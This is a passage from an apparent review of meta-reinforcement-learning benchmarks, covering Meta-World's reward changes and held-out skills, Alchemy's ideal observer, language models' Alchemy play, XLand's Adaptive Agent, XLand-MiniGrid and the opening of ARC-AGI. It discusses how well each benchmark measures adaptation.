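| Take the lid off a saucepan | 64.6% | 0% |
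| Pick and lift | 65.3% | 0% |

Before practice, the network could already push a button as reliably as it did its training tasks. If a benchmark had reported only success after practice, the button task would have looked like evidence of adaptation. PEARL started at about the same level as the other pretrained agents on the held-out tasks and did not improve, so Zhao and colleagues credit its successes to pretraining.

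They suspect that PEARL never learned to use its context because the training tasks looked so different that it could identify each one by sight. A further experiment fits this explanation: when all the tasks were button-pushing and only the button's colour varied, PEARL adapted to new colours without any change to its weights. After its weights were fine-tuned on three unseen Atari games, PEARL performed about as well as the other fine-tuned agents.

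Fine-tuning counts as adaptation, so the comparison is good evidence that an agent can adapt to visibly new tasks without meta-training, and that an agent that adapts only through its memory may not adapt to them at all. It is much weaker evidence about hidden goals, because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could always tell apart from a single observation, which removes most of the inference that PEARL and RL² are designed to do. The number of adaptation steps also differs greatly. In Yu and colleagues' ML10 experiments, MAML and RL² had ten attempts of 500 steps per task, or 5,000 steps, while fine-tuning on a Coinrun level took 2 million.

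Zhao and colleagues add that other researchers had found fine-tuning better than MAML and RL² on ML10 and ML45 too.

### The rewards that changed

Comparisons of Meta-World scores across papers have been unreliable because the benchmark's developers rewrote the reward functions without properly documenting the change. The maximum reward per step on the pick-and-place task fell from about 1,200 in the first version to 10 in the second. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) traced the difference between its own baseline scores and the original ones to this change, but later papers continued to mix the two versions.

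McLean and colleagues reran several methods with both sets of rewards. A published table for ten skills had listed the method MOORE at 88.7% and an older method, Soft Modularization, at 71.8%, but the MOORE score used the second set of rewards and the Soft Modularization score used the first. When McLean and colleagues used the second set for both methods, MOORE scored 83.2% and Soft Modularization scored 84.9%, so MOORE's apparent 17-point lead had come from the difference in rewards.

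Those two methods learn many skills at once and do not adapt to new ones. Among meta-learners, MAML scored about the same with either version, while RL² did much worse with the first, probably because it receives the raw reward as part of its input and very large rewards make RL² hard to train. Meta-World+, the revised benchmark, keeps both sets of rewards and lets researchers choose which set to use and which skills to train and test on.

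McLean and colleagues used this to add an intermediate setting with 25 training skills. MAML's success rate was about the same with 10, 25 or 45 training skills. In the regression experiments, more varied training eventually led transformers towards a general solution, but that took thousands of tasks. The robot result is also harder to interpret, because ML10 and ML45 have different held-out skills and one set may be easier.

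Papers do not always use the name ML10 for the same set of skills. *MATE* (2026) uses it for a mixture of ten skills that includes sweeping a puck into a hole, which is a held-out skill in the standard version.

### METTA and the separate scores

In October 2026, Najar and colleagues published METTA, which combines the two ways an agent can adapt, by changing its weights and by using its memory. While the agent acts, a small network inside its memory takes gradient steps to learn from the latest observations, actions and rewards. The small network's weights reset at the start of each attempt, but the agent keeps a summary of every finished attempt and looks up the relevant ones later. The agent's other weights stay fixed during the test.

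The researchers who tested METTA report success on new positions for familiar skills separately from success on held-out skills, so readers can see whether a method that does well on the familiar skills does poorly on the new ones. METTA succeeded more than 50% of the time on the held-out skills of ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 percentage points ahead of the other methods they tested. Comparing this with the 35.8% that Yu and colleagues reported for RL² is risky because the two studies differed in what the agents could see and how the researchers scored them.

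Two experiments that removed parts of METTA give a clearer picture of what it learns during the test. Without the summaries of earlier attempts, its success on held-out ML10 skills stayed around 30%, so experience from those attempts seems to add at least 20 percentage points. The reduced agent still had its memory within each attempt, so it is not quite a no-context baseline, but this comparison is the strongest evidence of adaptation to new skills among these results.

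In the other experiment, Najar and colleagues turned off the gradient steps inside METTA's memory, which let the agent learn within an attempt. This made little difference on ML10, which they explain by saying that the agent can see the goal and mainly has to identify the skill, which is easy. On the ML1 pushing task, where the skill is familiar but the goal is hidden, the agent without gradient steps did much worse on its first attempt and had still not caught up after 25.

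The summaries' contribution on new skills is less clear. Objects and goals may move between attempts, so the information that stays useful is how the skill works. Najar and colleagues also found that METTA's internal descriptions of held-out tasks lay close to those of related training tasks, which they take as a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation. It might equally mean that the agent tries familiar movements and remembers which one earned a reward. That would still be adaptation, but closer to task recognition than to learning a new skill.

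Other recent agents have not shared METTA's success. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ML45 to test an agent that relies on a form of posterior sampling. With enough randomness in its guesses, the agent did worse on its second attempt at the training skills but then improved steadily through 25 attempts. On the five held-out skills, its success stayed near zero at every setting, so its ability to adapt did not carry over to new skills.

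Imitation learning gives intermediate results. After brief fine-tuning, the system in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) succeeded on 56.8% of attempts at new skills in ML10 and 37.5% in ML45. Its success rates on the training skills were 87.2% and 79.1%, respectively.

### How much five skills can support

With five held-out skills, each contributes up to 20 percentage points to the average success rate, so the same average can describe very different abilities. An agent that averages 50% might succeed half the time at every skill, or it might master two, succeed half the time at a third and always fail at the other two.

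The ranking of methods also depends heavily on individual skills. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods on each held-out ML10 skill, averaging the ranks over the course of training. MAML has the best overall average, at 2.25, and the paper's own method, GLiBRL, is second at 2.50. Without the skill of sweeping a puck into a hole, GLiBRL leads 2.01 to 2.27. Putting a puck on a shelf hardly separates the methods, since five of the seven have exactly the same rank.

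Chance also affects the score. Suppose an agent can master half of the skills one might reasonably ask of a robot arm and fails completely at the rest. If we tested it on five skills chosen at random from the whole set, it would have a three-in-eight chance of scoring either 20% or less or 80% or more. Running the test with more random seeds or goal positions would measure its success on those five skills more precisely, but not its success on any others.

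The five test skills are not a random sample, since Yu and colleagues chose training skills to resemble them. They have also been public for years, so researchers can design methods with them in mind. A score near zero is strong evidence against general adaptation, because the agent failed even on skills close to its training. A score of 50% supports the narrower claim that the agent can apply or recombine familiar movements on related objects.

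Researchers could test more of Meta-World's 50 skills by rotating which ones they hold out from training. Zhao and colleagues did this on a small scale in RLBench, holding out each of five tasks in turn. In Meta-World, rotating through ten groups of five would test every skill but require ten times as much training. All 50 skills would still involve one arm at one table, and McLean and colleagues call for a wider range of tasks and different robot bodies. If Grigsby and colleagues are right that 45 skills are too few to learn adaptation from, rotation would improve the measurement but not the agents' ability to adapt. Improving that ability would take far more kinds of task than people can build by hand, which is why later projects such as XLand generate them by program.

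## Alchemy: a game whose best possible score is known

A success rate of 36% on Meta-World's new skills is hard to judge, because nobody knows what a perfect learner would score with the same ten attempts. Researchers can work this out for *Alchemy*, a game DeepMind released in 2021. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built it because they found earlier tests of meta-reinforcement learning either too simple to be interesting, like choosing between slot machines, or too opaque to analyse, like collections of Atari games. Their game has a fairly rich hidden structure, but a program generates all of it from rules they wrote down.

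### Stones, potions and a hidden cube

The player has a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each one shows its current value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The player earns a stone's value by dropping it into the cauldron. A game consists of ten 60-second attempts, each with new stones and potions.

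The latent variable is the "chemistry", which determines how much each kind of stone is worth and what each potion does to it. The chemistry stays the same for all ten attempts in a game, and the program draws a new one for the next game.

Every chemistry is a version of the same cube, whose eight corners are the kinds of stone that can occur in that game. A potion moves a stone along an edge. One corner is worth 15 points, its three neighbours 1 point each, the next three −1 each, and the far corner −3. Within a game, potions of one colour always move stones in the same direction. The colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects (red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise), so if red shrinks stones in one game, green enlarges them. These rules hold in every game, so an agent can learn them in training.

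The agent has to work out the rest from scratch. There are 32 ways to match appearances to corners, 48 ways to match potions to directions, and 109 patterns of missing edges, where a potion has no effect on stones it would otherwise change. Together, these make 167,424 possible chemistries.

### What four potions reveal

Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, turned Alchemy into a text game and published extracts from one played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version every stone is small or large, blue or purple, and round or pointy. The first attempt began with these three:

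- small, purple, pointy: −1
- small, blue, pointy: 1
- large, purple, pointy: 1

Someone who knows the rules can identify the best stone before using a potion. The first two stones differ only in colour, and the blue one is worth more, so blue is better than purple. The same kind of comparison shows that large is better than small. The first stone is worth −1, which means it is exactly two steps from the best corner. Its colour and size account for both steps, so its pointy shape must already be right. The best stone, worth 15 points, is therefore large, blue and pointy.

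The potions take a little longer. The table uses four results from the same attempt and, for now, leaves out the possibility of missing edges.

| Result | What follows | Ways to match potions to directions |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 48 |
| Pink does nothing to the small purple pointy stone | Pink pushes towards small, purple or pointy | 24 |
| Turquoise makes that stone large | Turquoise enlarges stones, so pink shrinks them | 8 |
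| Red turns the small blue pointy stone purple | Red and green change colour | 2 |
| Yellow does nothing to a pointy stone | Yellow makes stones pointy, so orange makes them round | 1 |

Four potions settle the effects of all six colours, including green, although there was no green potion on the table.

Missing edges make the reasoning harder because a potion that does nothing rules out fewer chemistries. The stone may already be at that end of the cube, or the edge may not exist. Gemini noted in this game that turquoise enlarged purple stones but seemed to have no effect on blue ones. To turn the small blue stone into the best one, a player would have to make it purple first, lowering its value to −1, then enlarge it and turn it blue again.

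### The ideal observer

Wang and colleagues wrote a program, the ideal observer, that does this reasoning without mistakes. It keeps an exact posterior over all the chemistries and updates it after every result. Before each move, it simulates every pairing of a stone with a potion or the cauldron and weights the possible outcomes by their probability. It does the same for the moves that could follow, up to the end of the attempt, and then picks the move with the highest expected score.

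The first program may score slightly below the true optimum because it does not plan across all ten attempts, which would take far too much computation. A second program, the oracle, is given the chemistry at the start, and no player can beat it on average. The true optimum therefore lies between their average scores, 284.4 and 288.5, so not knowing the chemistry lowers the best possible average score by at most about 1.4%.

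A random heuristic, at the other end, picks a stone at random and dips it into random potions until the stone is worth 15 points or the potions run out, then cashes in whatever has a positive value. It can read the markers but stores nothing about the potions, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a no-context baseline.

Wang and colleagues tested two reinforcement learning agents with memory: IMPALA, which uses a recurrent network, and V-MPO, which uses a transformer. The last column below shows where each player's score falls on the scale from the random heuristic's score to the ideal observer's.

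| Player | Average score over 1,000 games | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 | −4% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| V-MPO | 156.2 | 8% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |

Comparing V-MPO's 156 points with the reference players' scores shows that it had learned to handle stones and potions but hardly benefited from the chemistry.

### Where the missing points went

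The gap could still have come from errors in perception, movement or planning. To rule out the first two, Wang and colleagues made a symbolic version, in which the agent receives a list of the stones and potions and chooses which stone and potion to combine. After a billion training games, V-MPO scored 155.4, no better than in the 3D version.

The Alchemy paper then tested whether V-MPO had failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Feeding the agent's moves and their results into the ideal observer's posterior narrowed it sharply, so the agent's own experiments had revealed the chemistry. Yet V-MPO used as many potions in the tenth attempt as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer, so the information in V-MPO's context made little difference to its play. Some later benchmarks separate the two abilities by swapping agents between exploring and scoring.

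Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned that paired potions have opposite effects. They wrote two artificial players, identical except that only one had this fact built in, and compared how well each predicted an agent's moves. The player without it better predicted the moves of both V-MPO and the random heuristic.

Next they gave the agent extra information. In the symbolic game, adding the true chemistry to its input raised its score almost to the ideal observer's. Adding the ideal observer's posterior instead, which contains only what the agent could have inferred itself, helped nearly as much. With this input the agent also used fewer potions in later attempts, and its moves fitted the player that knew about the pairs. V-MPO could evidently plan well enough when it was given the results of the inference. In 3D the same inputs helped much less until the agent also received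 the symbolic list of objects, so it also had trouble relating the chemistry to its visual input.

The last kind of help changed only the training. Besides earning points, the agent had to predict the number of stones of each appearance and potions of each colour on the table. In the symbolic game the input already contains these counts, yet predicting them brought V-MPO close to the ideal observer with no extra information at test time. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less, perhaps because that is about as hard as playing well.

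Wang and colleagues describe their main result as "a frank and specific failure of meta-learning". That description is fair for agents trained on reward alone. The counting experiment suggests that the training signal caused the failure, since much the same network could infer the chemistry after learning to represent the objects properly.

### Why simpler tasks gave the opposite result

V-MPO failed on Alchemy, but a year earlier Mikulik and colleagues had found near-optimal behaviour in recurrent networks on small prediction and slot-machine tasks. They also compared these networks with the optimal agents internally, by training a small network to translate the recurrent agent's memory into the optimal agent's. Given the translated memory, the optimal agent nearly always produced the same output as the recurrent agent.

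Translating in the other direction, from the optimal predictor's states to the network's, worked less well. An optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. A recurrent network may store the two sequences differently, and a translation cannot produce two different states from the same input. On the slot machines, a match between memory states was weak evidence because untrained networks often matched about as well. Even a random network keeps a distinct trace of almost everything it has received, so the matching outputs are more convincing than the matching memory states.

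According to Mikulik and colleagues, a network reaches Bayes-optimal behaviour only if it can represent the optimal policy and training produces that policy. In Alchemy, the first condition seems to have roughly held, since V-MPO did well after the counting exercise, but training on reward alone did not produce the optimal policy.

The difference in how the two kinds of task give rewards probably explains this. For two slot machines that either pay or don't, an optimal player needs four numbers, the wins and losses on each machine. Counting slightly more accurately earns slightly more, so training can improve the agent gradually. In Alchemy, learning what red does earns nothing until the player combines it with other potions to reach the 15-point stone. Random dipping earns half the ideal observer's score, and an agent that half understands the cube may do no better. A symbolic game also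 lasts 200 steps, compared with 20 in Mikulik and colleagues' tasks.

*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers, 2022) reports a much higher score from training on prediction. A transformer learned to predict what would happen next in a million symbolic games of random moves, a thousandth as many games as V-MPO had needed. A search program then used these predictions to look ahead, and scored 79.3 with 100 search steps per move, 207.1 with 1,250 and 251.5 with 10,000. The highest score closes 76% of the gap. A network cannot reliably predict a potion's effect without inferring the chemistry from earlier results, so this training rewards inference directly, whether or not it leads to points.

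Neither study kept any chemistries out of training, but *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) did, using only cubes with no missing edges. A small transformer was given the effects of two potion pairs and had to predict the effect of a potion from the third. In the training runs that succeeded, it learned in stages. It first learned to choose among the eight stones in the current chemistry instead of all 108 that can ever occur. It then learned to pick a neighbour of the starting stone, which it could identify from the point values, and finally to pick the right neighbour. Because it could do this for chemistries it had never trained on, it must have learned something about the cube in general. But it was given all its evidence, so it never had to choose an experiment.

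### Language models play Alchemy

The latest language-model results come from Sawyer and colleagues, who extended their study in 2025 to models released that year. They ran ten games per condition and reported each model's score as a fraction of the oracle's. With only a basic description of the game, Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat the random heuristic, o4-mini beat it by a smaller margin, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not significantly beat it.

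No model's score rose significantly from the first attempt to the last five. Sawyer and colleagues attribute Gemini's flat curve to it learning enough during the first attempt to do well straight away. Comparing scores between attempts can't detect learning that happens within the first one.

Stating some of the permanent rules in the prompt, such as the potion pairs and the range of values, greatly improved the scores of every model except Gemini, which gained only slightly. Having the model write a summary after each attempt and play the next one from its notes raised average scores less, but every model except o4-mini then improved significantly over the course of the game. The summaries contained only information that was already in the prompt, so the models had been failing to use evidence they had, much as V-MPO had.

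In a harder test, the chemistry changed without warning after ten attempts. With summaries and some of the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fully, while o4-mini and GPT-4o fell to the level of the random heuristic. GPT-4o had been improving well before the change, so learning one chemistry did not guarantee that it could switch to another. Without this help, the performance of Gemini and Claude also collapsed.

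Alchemy had been public since 2021, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it. When Sawyer and colleagues asked the models about the game, their answers showed no knowledge of the potion pairs or the highest and lowest values. A model can use information that it fails to report, but Gemini's notes support the finding. After the first attempt, they listed the large blue pointy stone as worth 1 point, although the opening stones imply 15. After five attempts, they still listed the pink potion as having no effect, although knowing that it is paired with turquoise would have been enough to correct this. Even a model that had memorised the rules would have had to work out each game's chemistry.

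Ten games is a small sample, and these models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's best models would play.

### The price of a known optimum

The ideal observer is possible only because Alchemy is small and follows fixed rules. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified Alchemy in which an agent may test any stone with any potion and tries only to learn the chemistry. An exact program can list every possible chemistry and eliminate those that contradict a result. Elmoznino and colleagues then made one kind of stone change at random. A contradictory result might now be noise, so the exact calculation became impractical and they judged the agents with a trained transformer instead. Agents rewarded for finding surprising results did well in the version without this randomness, but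 worse than random choice in the noisy one.

Alchemy has a fixed set of 167,424 chemistries, so over a billion training games V-MPO trained on each one about 6,000 times on average. A perfect score in the symbolic game would therefore show that an agent recognises tasks very well, but not that it could handle a chemistry not based on a cube.

Language models, by contrast, have not trained on the game, so they have to discover both the cube and the chemistry, while the ideal observer already knows the cube. Part of their shortfall therefore comes from missing background knowledge, and the score alone doesn't separate that part from the rest.

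Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, avoid this by putting each task's parameters in the prompt. Their agent has to identify a hidden target by consulting unreliable tools. Because the prompt states each tool's cost and error rate, the agent starts with the same information as the optimal player, whose strategy they can compute exactly. They found that agents trained on different rewards learned different strategies. An agent that can infer the task can therefore still fall short of the optimum because its training rewarded something else, such as steps that look useful one at a time.

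## XLand and the Adaptive Agent: billions of generated tasks

XLand, another DeepMind environment, has far more varied tasks than Alchemy, but nobody can compute the best possible score on them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in the second version of XLand. They reported that AdA adapts to new tasks within minutes, about as quickly as human players.

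### Worlds, goals and hidden rules

XLand is a simulated 3D space that the agent sees in first person. Each task combines a world (a landscape with objects in it) and a game (a goal and usually some rules). Objects come in four shapes and three colours. A goal is a relation between two things, such as the player holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward while the relation is true.

The rules, called production rules, are inspired by Alchemy. When a rule's condition is met, the objects in the condition disappear and others may appear. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn the two into a purple cube.

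A program builds each game backwards from a randomly chosen goal. It adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to get the objects it needs. It also adds up to ten irrelevant objects, along with some dead-end rules that can use up necessary objects and make the task unsolvable. Finally, it randomly hides parts of the rules. The agent always sees the goal, but it may learn only that a rule exists, or see the rule with an object or relation blanked out.

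Bauer and colleagues estimate that goals and rules can form at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. For training, they generated a fixed pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

### Training over repeated attempts

During training, AdA attempts each task up to six times in a row. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each attempt, except for the direction the agent faces, but AdA keeps its memory until the task changes. At test time, it adapts through this memory alone, as RL² does.

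The agent's memory is a transformer that can draw on about 1,800 past steps, or four minutes of play. A plain recurrent network of the same size did not adapt. When Bauer and colleagues gave the recurrent network access to its stored past states, it achieved most of the transformer's performance.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for AdA to learn much from, so Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of choosing better ones. The first runs AdA and a policy that does nothing ten times each on a new task, and accepts the task only if their scores differ enough and AdA is not already doing too well. The second, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own reward are least accurate in the last attempt. Errors in early attempts are normal because AdA is still exploring, but errors in the last attempt suggest it has more to learn.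 Both methods did much better than random selection, and replay did best, especially when AdA had many attempts.

The main single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps, which took five weeks on 64 specialised chips. At AdA's rate of 7.5 actions a second, those steps amount to over 400 years of play.

### How the score works

Bauer and colleagues vary how many attempts AdA gets and count only the reward from the last one. With eight attempts, the first seven are practice. The score with a single attempt is close to a no-context baseline, although AdA can still learn something within that attempt. They measure adaptation as the rise from this score to the score with several attempts.

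To make scores comparable across tasks, AdA's score on each task is its reward divided by the reward earned by a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as the fine-tuned copy. This is a weaker standard than Alchemy's ideal observer, because a mediocre performance can still score 1 if the fine-tuned copy also misses the best solution.

AdA also receives the number of attempts it has left, but its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight. An optimal player with many attempts might give up reward in the first to gather information, like the button agent that presses the switch. Bauer and colleagues suggest that XLand may not require this, or that training discouraged it, since AdA learns from the rewards of all its attempts and values later rewards less.

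### Finding a hidden rule

In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world does not contain one at the start. There are two hidden rules. When object A touches object B, they turn into a black cube. When C touches B, both vanish, and the agent can no longer make the cube in that attempt.

In an easier version, the agent sees both rules except for the objects that trigger them. It knows that one pair makes the cube, that another pair vanishes, and that the two pairs share an object. If A, B and C are the only objects and there is enough time, a perfect player can reason as follows:

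1. There are three possible pairs, so the first one it tries has a one-in-three chance each of making the cube, vanishing or doing nothing.
2. If nothing happens, the player has tried A with C, so B must be the shared object. It then has an even chance of choosing the right partner for B.
3. The chance of success in the first attempt is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.
4. If the player loses a pair, it knows in the next attempt which pair to avoid. Any wrong choice that remains is harmless, so it is certain to succeed.

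AdA played the harder version, in which the rules are fully hidden. In one example from Bauer and colleagues, it hit the dead end on its first attempt and scored 0 points. On the second it found the right pair and scored 13. On the third it scored 16 because it made the cube sooner, which left more time to earn reward for holding it.

The world's layout stays the same between attempts, so rising scores can also come from remembering where things are. Five of the 30 hand-made single-player tasks have no production rules and mainly test whether the agent can find and remember a route. That skill counts as adaptation, but it does not involve inferring a rule. Isolating rule inference would require moving the objects between attempts while keeping the rules the same.

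### Results on new tasks

The main test set has 1,000 tasks from the same generator as the training tasks.

| Measure | One attempt | Thirteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks on which AdA scores above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score that AdA reaches or exceeds on 80% of tasks | 0.04 | 0.61 |

AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks, and kept improving beyond the six attempts used in training. It earned some reward on 88% of tasks in the first attempt. Some of this early success probably required little inference, because the generator leaves parts of many rules visible. The second row is therefore more informative, because it reflects the harder tasks, where AdA started near zero.

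AdA scored about as well on its first attempt as a similar agent trained only on single attempts, so training for repeated attempts did not hurt AdA's first attempt.

For the human comparison, 100 people learned the controls and game mechanics on 23 practice tasks, then played the 30 hand-made tasks. No one repeated a task with a different number of attempts, because researchers cannot reset a person's memory. Median scores rose with more attempts for both AdA and the players, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply.

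This is stronger evidence of how fast scores rise than of how well AdA and people play. Some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also rescaled each group's results to its own range before comparing them. The comparison also does not account for differences in preparation. AdA had practised in XLand for centuries of simulated time, while the players had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of experience outside XLand.

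### Larger networks, longer memories and more tasks

Bauer and colleagues varied the size of AdA's transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Larger networks scored higher, and the advantage was greater with more attempts, so size helped adaptation more than immediate success. But larger networks need more computation to run, and when every network was given the same total computation, scores fell beyond about 57 million transformer parameters.

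Extending the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps also helped, again mostly when agents had more attempts. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts. Agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory could keep adapting for over half an hour.

Bauer and colleagues compared training on the 25 billion tasks with training on a pool of 200 million, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, and the gap was wider for the larger of two networks, which suggests that larger networks overfit more easily to a small pool. Similarly, in the regression experiments, networks with more capacity often needed more tasks before they stopped memorising. But the larger XLand pool had more worlds as well as more games, so this comparison can't separate learning to navigate from learning to find rules.

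These comparisons used one training run per setting. Bauer and colleagues justify this by reporting that five runs of a smaller AdA differed little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in their median scores.

### Held out from what?

A program checked every test task against the training pool and rejected it if the same combination of goal and rules was already there. The landscapes in the main test set were also new. But this is a narrow definition of "held out", because a game counts as new even if it differs from a training game only in the colour of one object in one rule.

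The parts of a test task are rarely new. A single-player goal in XLand applies one of four relations, with or without "not", to two things, each of which is the player or one of 12 kinds of object. That allows at most 4 × 2 × 13 × 13 = 1,352 goals. In a pool of 500,000 games, each goal would appear about 370 times on average, so AdA could have practised almost every goal in the test set.

There is still a good case that AdA adapts. It can't have memorised the answers, because the test combinations were absent from training. Each training attempt lasted at least 75 steps, so 100 billion steps allowed at most 1.3 billion attempts, which could cover only about 5% of the 25 billion training tasks.

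Bauer and colleagues built four tasks by hand, called Same Signature, to rule out a policy that ignores the results of its actions. The tasks share the same world, objects, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start. One requires bringing together two objects of the same colour, while another requires triggering three rules. An agent that ignored what happened would play all four the same way. To tell them apart, an agent has to use the context, as it does with shuffled labels in image tasks.

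AdA may succeed through recognition, having learned one general procedure for a family of tasks that its training covered densely. It would bring objects together, remember what happens, and repeat whatever worked. That procedure would solve many XLand tasks without any new kind of learning. AdA's failures fit this account. In Spacer Tool, two objects have to end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player must push them with a third object. AdA could not solve this task, although people could, and training tasks almost never require using one object as a tool to move another.

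AdA still failed at Spacer Tool after an expert human demonstrated the solution in the first attempt, and the copy fine-tuned on the hand-made tasks failed too. In an easier task, AdA had to find a yellow cube on the right-hand path, but it tended to take the left-hand path for several attempts, although it got no reward there. A single demonstration corrected this. AdA could evidently use what the demonstration showed, but its own failures had not been enough to change a habit from training.

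AdA seems to infer new combinations of familiar parts, which falls between recognising a task from a stored list and learning a new kind of rule. It could not have picked the test games from a stored list because it had not seen them before. The test results are strong evidence that AdA can infer such combinations, but they give little reason to expect it to learn a rule that XLand's generator could not produce.

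A stricter test would exclude a whole type of goal or rule from training. Researchers outside DeepMind cannot run this test on XLand because it is not public.

### XLand-MiniGrid

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open alternative on a flat grid. It can give an agent millions of steps of experience per second. Its tasks again have goals, chains of rules, irrelevant objects and dead ends, but the agent normally sees neither the goal nor the rules. Objects move to random positions at each reset, so remembering a rule helps much more in the next attempt than remembering a route.

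The release includes four benchmarks of increasing difficulty, each with one million sets of rules. The two hardest also come in versions with three million. A task can have up to 18 rules. Nikulin and colleagues trained an RL² agent and tested it over 25 attempts on each of 4,096 tasks. Its performance was far from optimal, especially on the harder tasks. On the most varied benchmark, it remained so even after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA had.

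The stricter test left some types of goal out of training but kept all the types of rule. The agent did much worse on the missing goal types in every benchmark, including the simplest, whose tasks need no chain of rules. This is evidence that varied training within a task family doesn't automatically prepare an agent for a new type of task.

It is weaker evidence about AdA, because the open agent couldn't see its goal and used a recurrent network of the kind that had failed to adapt in XLand. An agent that has never earned reward for a certain type of goal has little reason to try it, and may need to achieve it by accident before it can learn anything. AdA would at least see a description of the goal.

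More recent papers often use XLand-MiniGrid for other purposes. *ARM-FM* (2025) tests a method for tasks with several stages on the first 1,000 tasks of the medium benchmark. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses three fixed tasks, so its agents do not have to work out a new task each time. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the goals and rules hidden from the agent, but takes them from the simulator to compute the steps that solve each task. Text describing these steps then serves as an extra training signal, much as counting stones and potions did for the agent in Alchemy.

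*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows how easy it is to misread a comparison between agents with and without memory. Its agents had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a small map, and could see only the area in front of them. A recurrent network succeeded 25 percentage points more often than a smaller network without memory. But the gap shrank to 3.3 points when the memoryless network was as large as the recurrent one and received the current time step as input. Making the memoryless network larger without this input had no measurable benefit.

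Most of the apparent benefit of memory had come from tracking the time, which matters because attempts end at a fixed limit and the reward shrinks with each step. AdA receives the remaining time directly, so this doesn't explain why its scores rise. But an agent without memory is a fair no-context baseline only if it also receives the remaining time.

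## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: unique puzzles and the training sets built to cover them

XLand's training and test tasks came from one generator, so AdA could practise almost every goal it would later face. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI) to prevent that kind of preparation. People wrote its grid puzzles by hand, and each puzzle follows its own rule. AI systems did poorly on the first version, released in 2019, for about five years. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best model solved more than 95% of it. Models had become much better at working out rules, but developers may also have trained them on puzzles that covered most of the possibilities, without seeing the hidden ones.

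### A small puzzle, worked through

Each puzzle has a few example pairs, usually about three. A pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that the rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce its output. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see the values as colours, while language models usually receive them as digits. Here is a very small puzzle of this kind, with 0 for an empty cell:

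```
   Example 1            Example 2            Example 3            Test
4 0 0    0 0 4       0 0 0    0 0 0       0 0 0    0 0 0       0 2 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 →  0 0 0       6 0 0 →  0 0 6       0 0 0 →  0 0 0       8 0 0 →  ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0       0 0 0    0 0 0       0 7 0    0 0 7       0 0 3    ? ? ?
```

At least three rules fit the first example: mirror the grid, rotate it 90 degrees clockwise, or slide each coloured cell to the right-hand edge. The second example rules out rotation, which would put the 6 in the middle of the top row. The third rules out mirroring, which would leave the 7 where it was. That leaves sliding, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 2, 0 0 8 and 0 0 3.

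This is task inference, but it is harder than in the button room, where the agent knew the four possible tasks in advance. The puzzle solver gets no list of possible rules, so it has to think of sliding before it can check that idea against the examples.

The solver has two attempts at each test input, and every cell must be right. Even a 3-by-3 grid can be filled with ten values in a billion ways, so guessing scores practically nothing. The no-context baseline, in which the system sees only the test input, is also zero because that input doesn't reveal the rule, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024). A system can't recall an answer unless it has already seen that particular puzzle.

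### Skill-acquisition efficiency and the hidden sets

Chollet introduced the puzzles alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Skill at a task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how much knowledge and practice it took. A program that becomes good at chess after a billion games has learned less efficiently than a person who gets equally good after a thousand.

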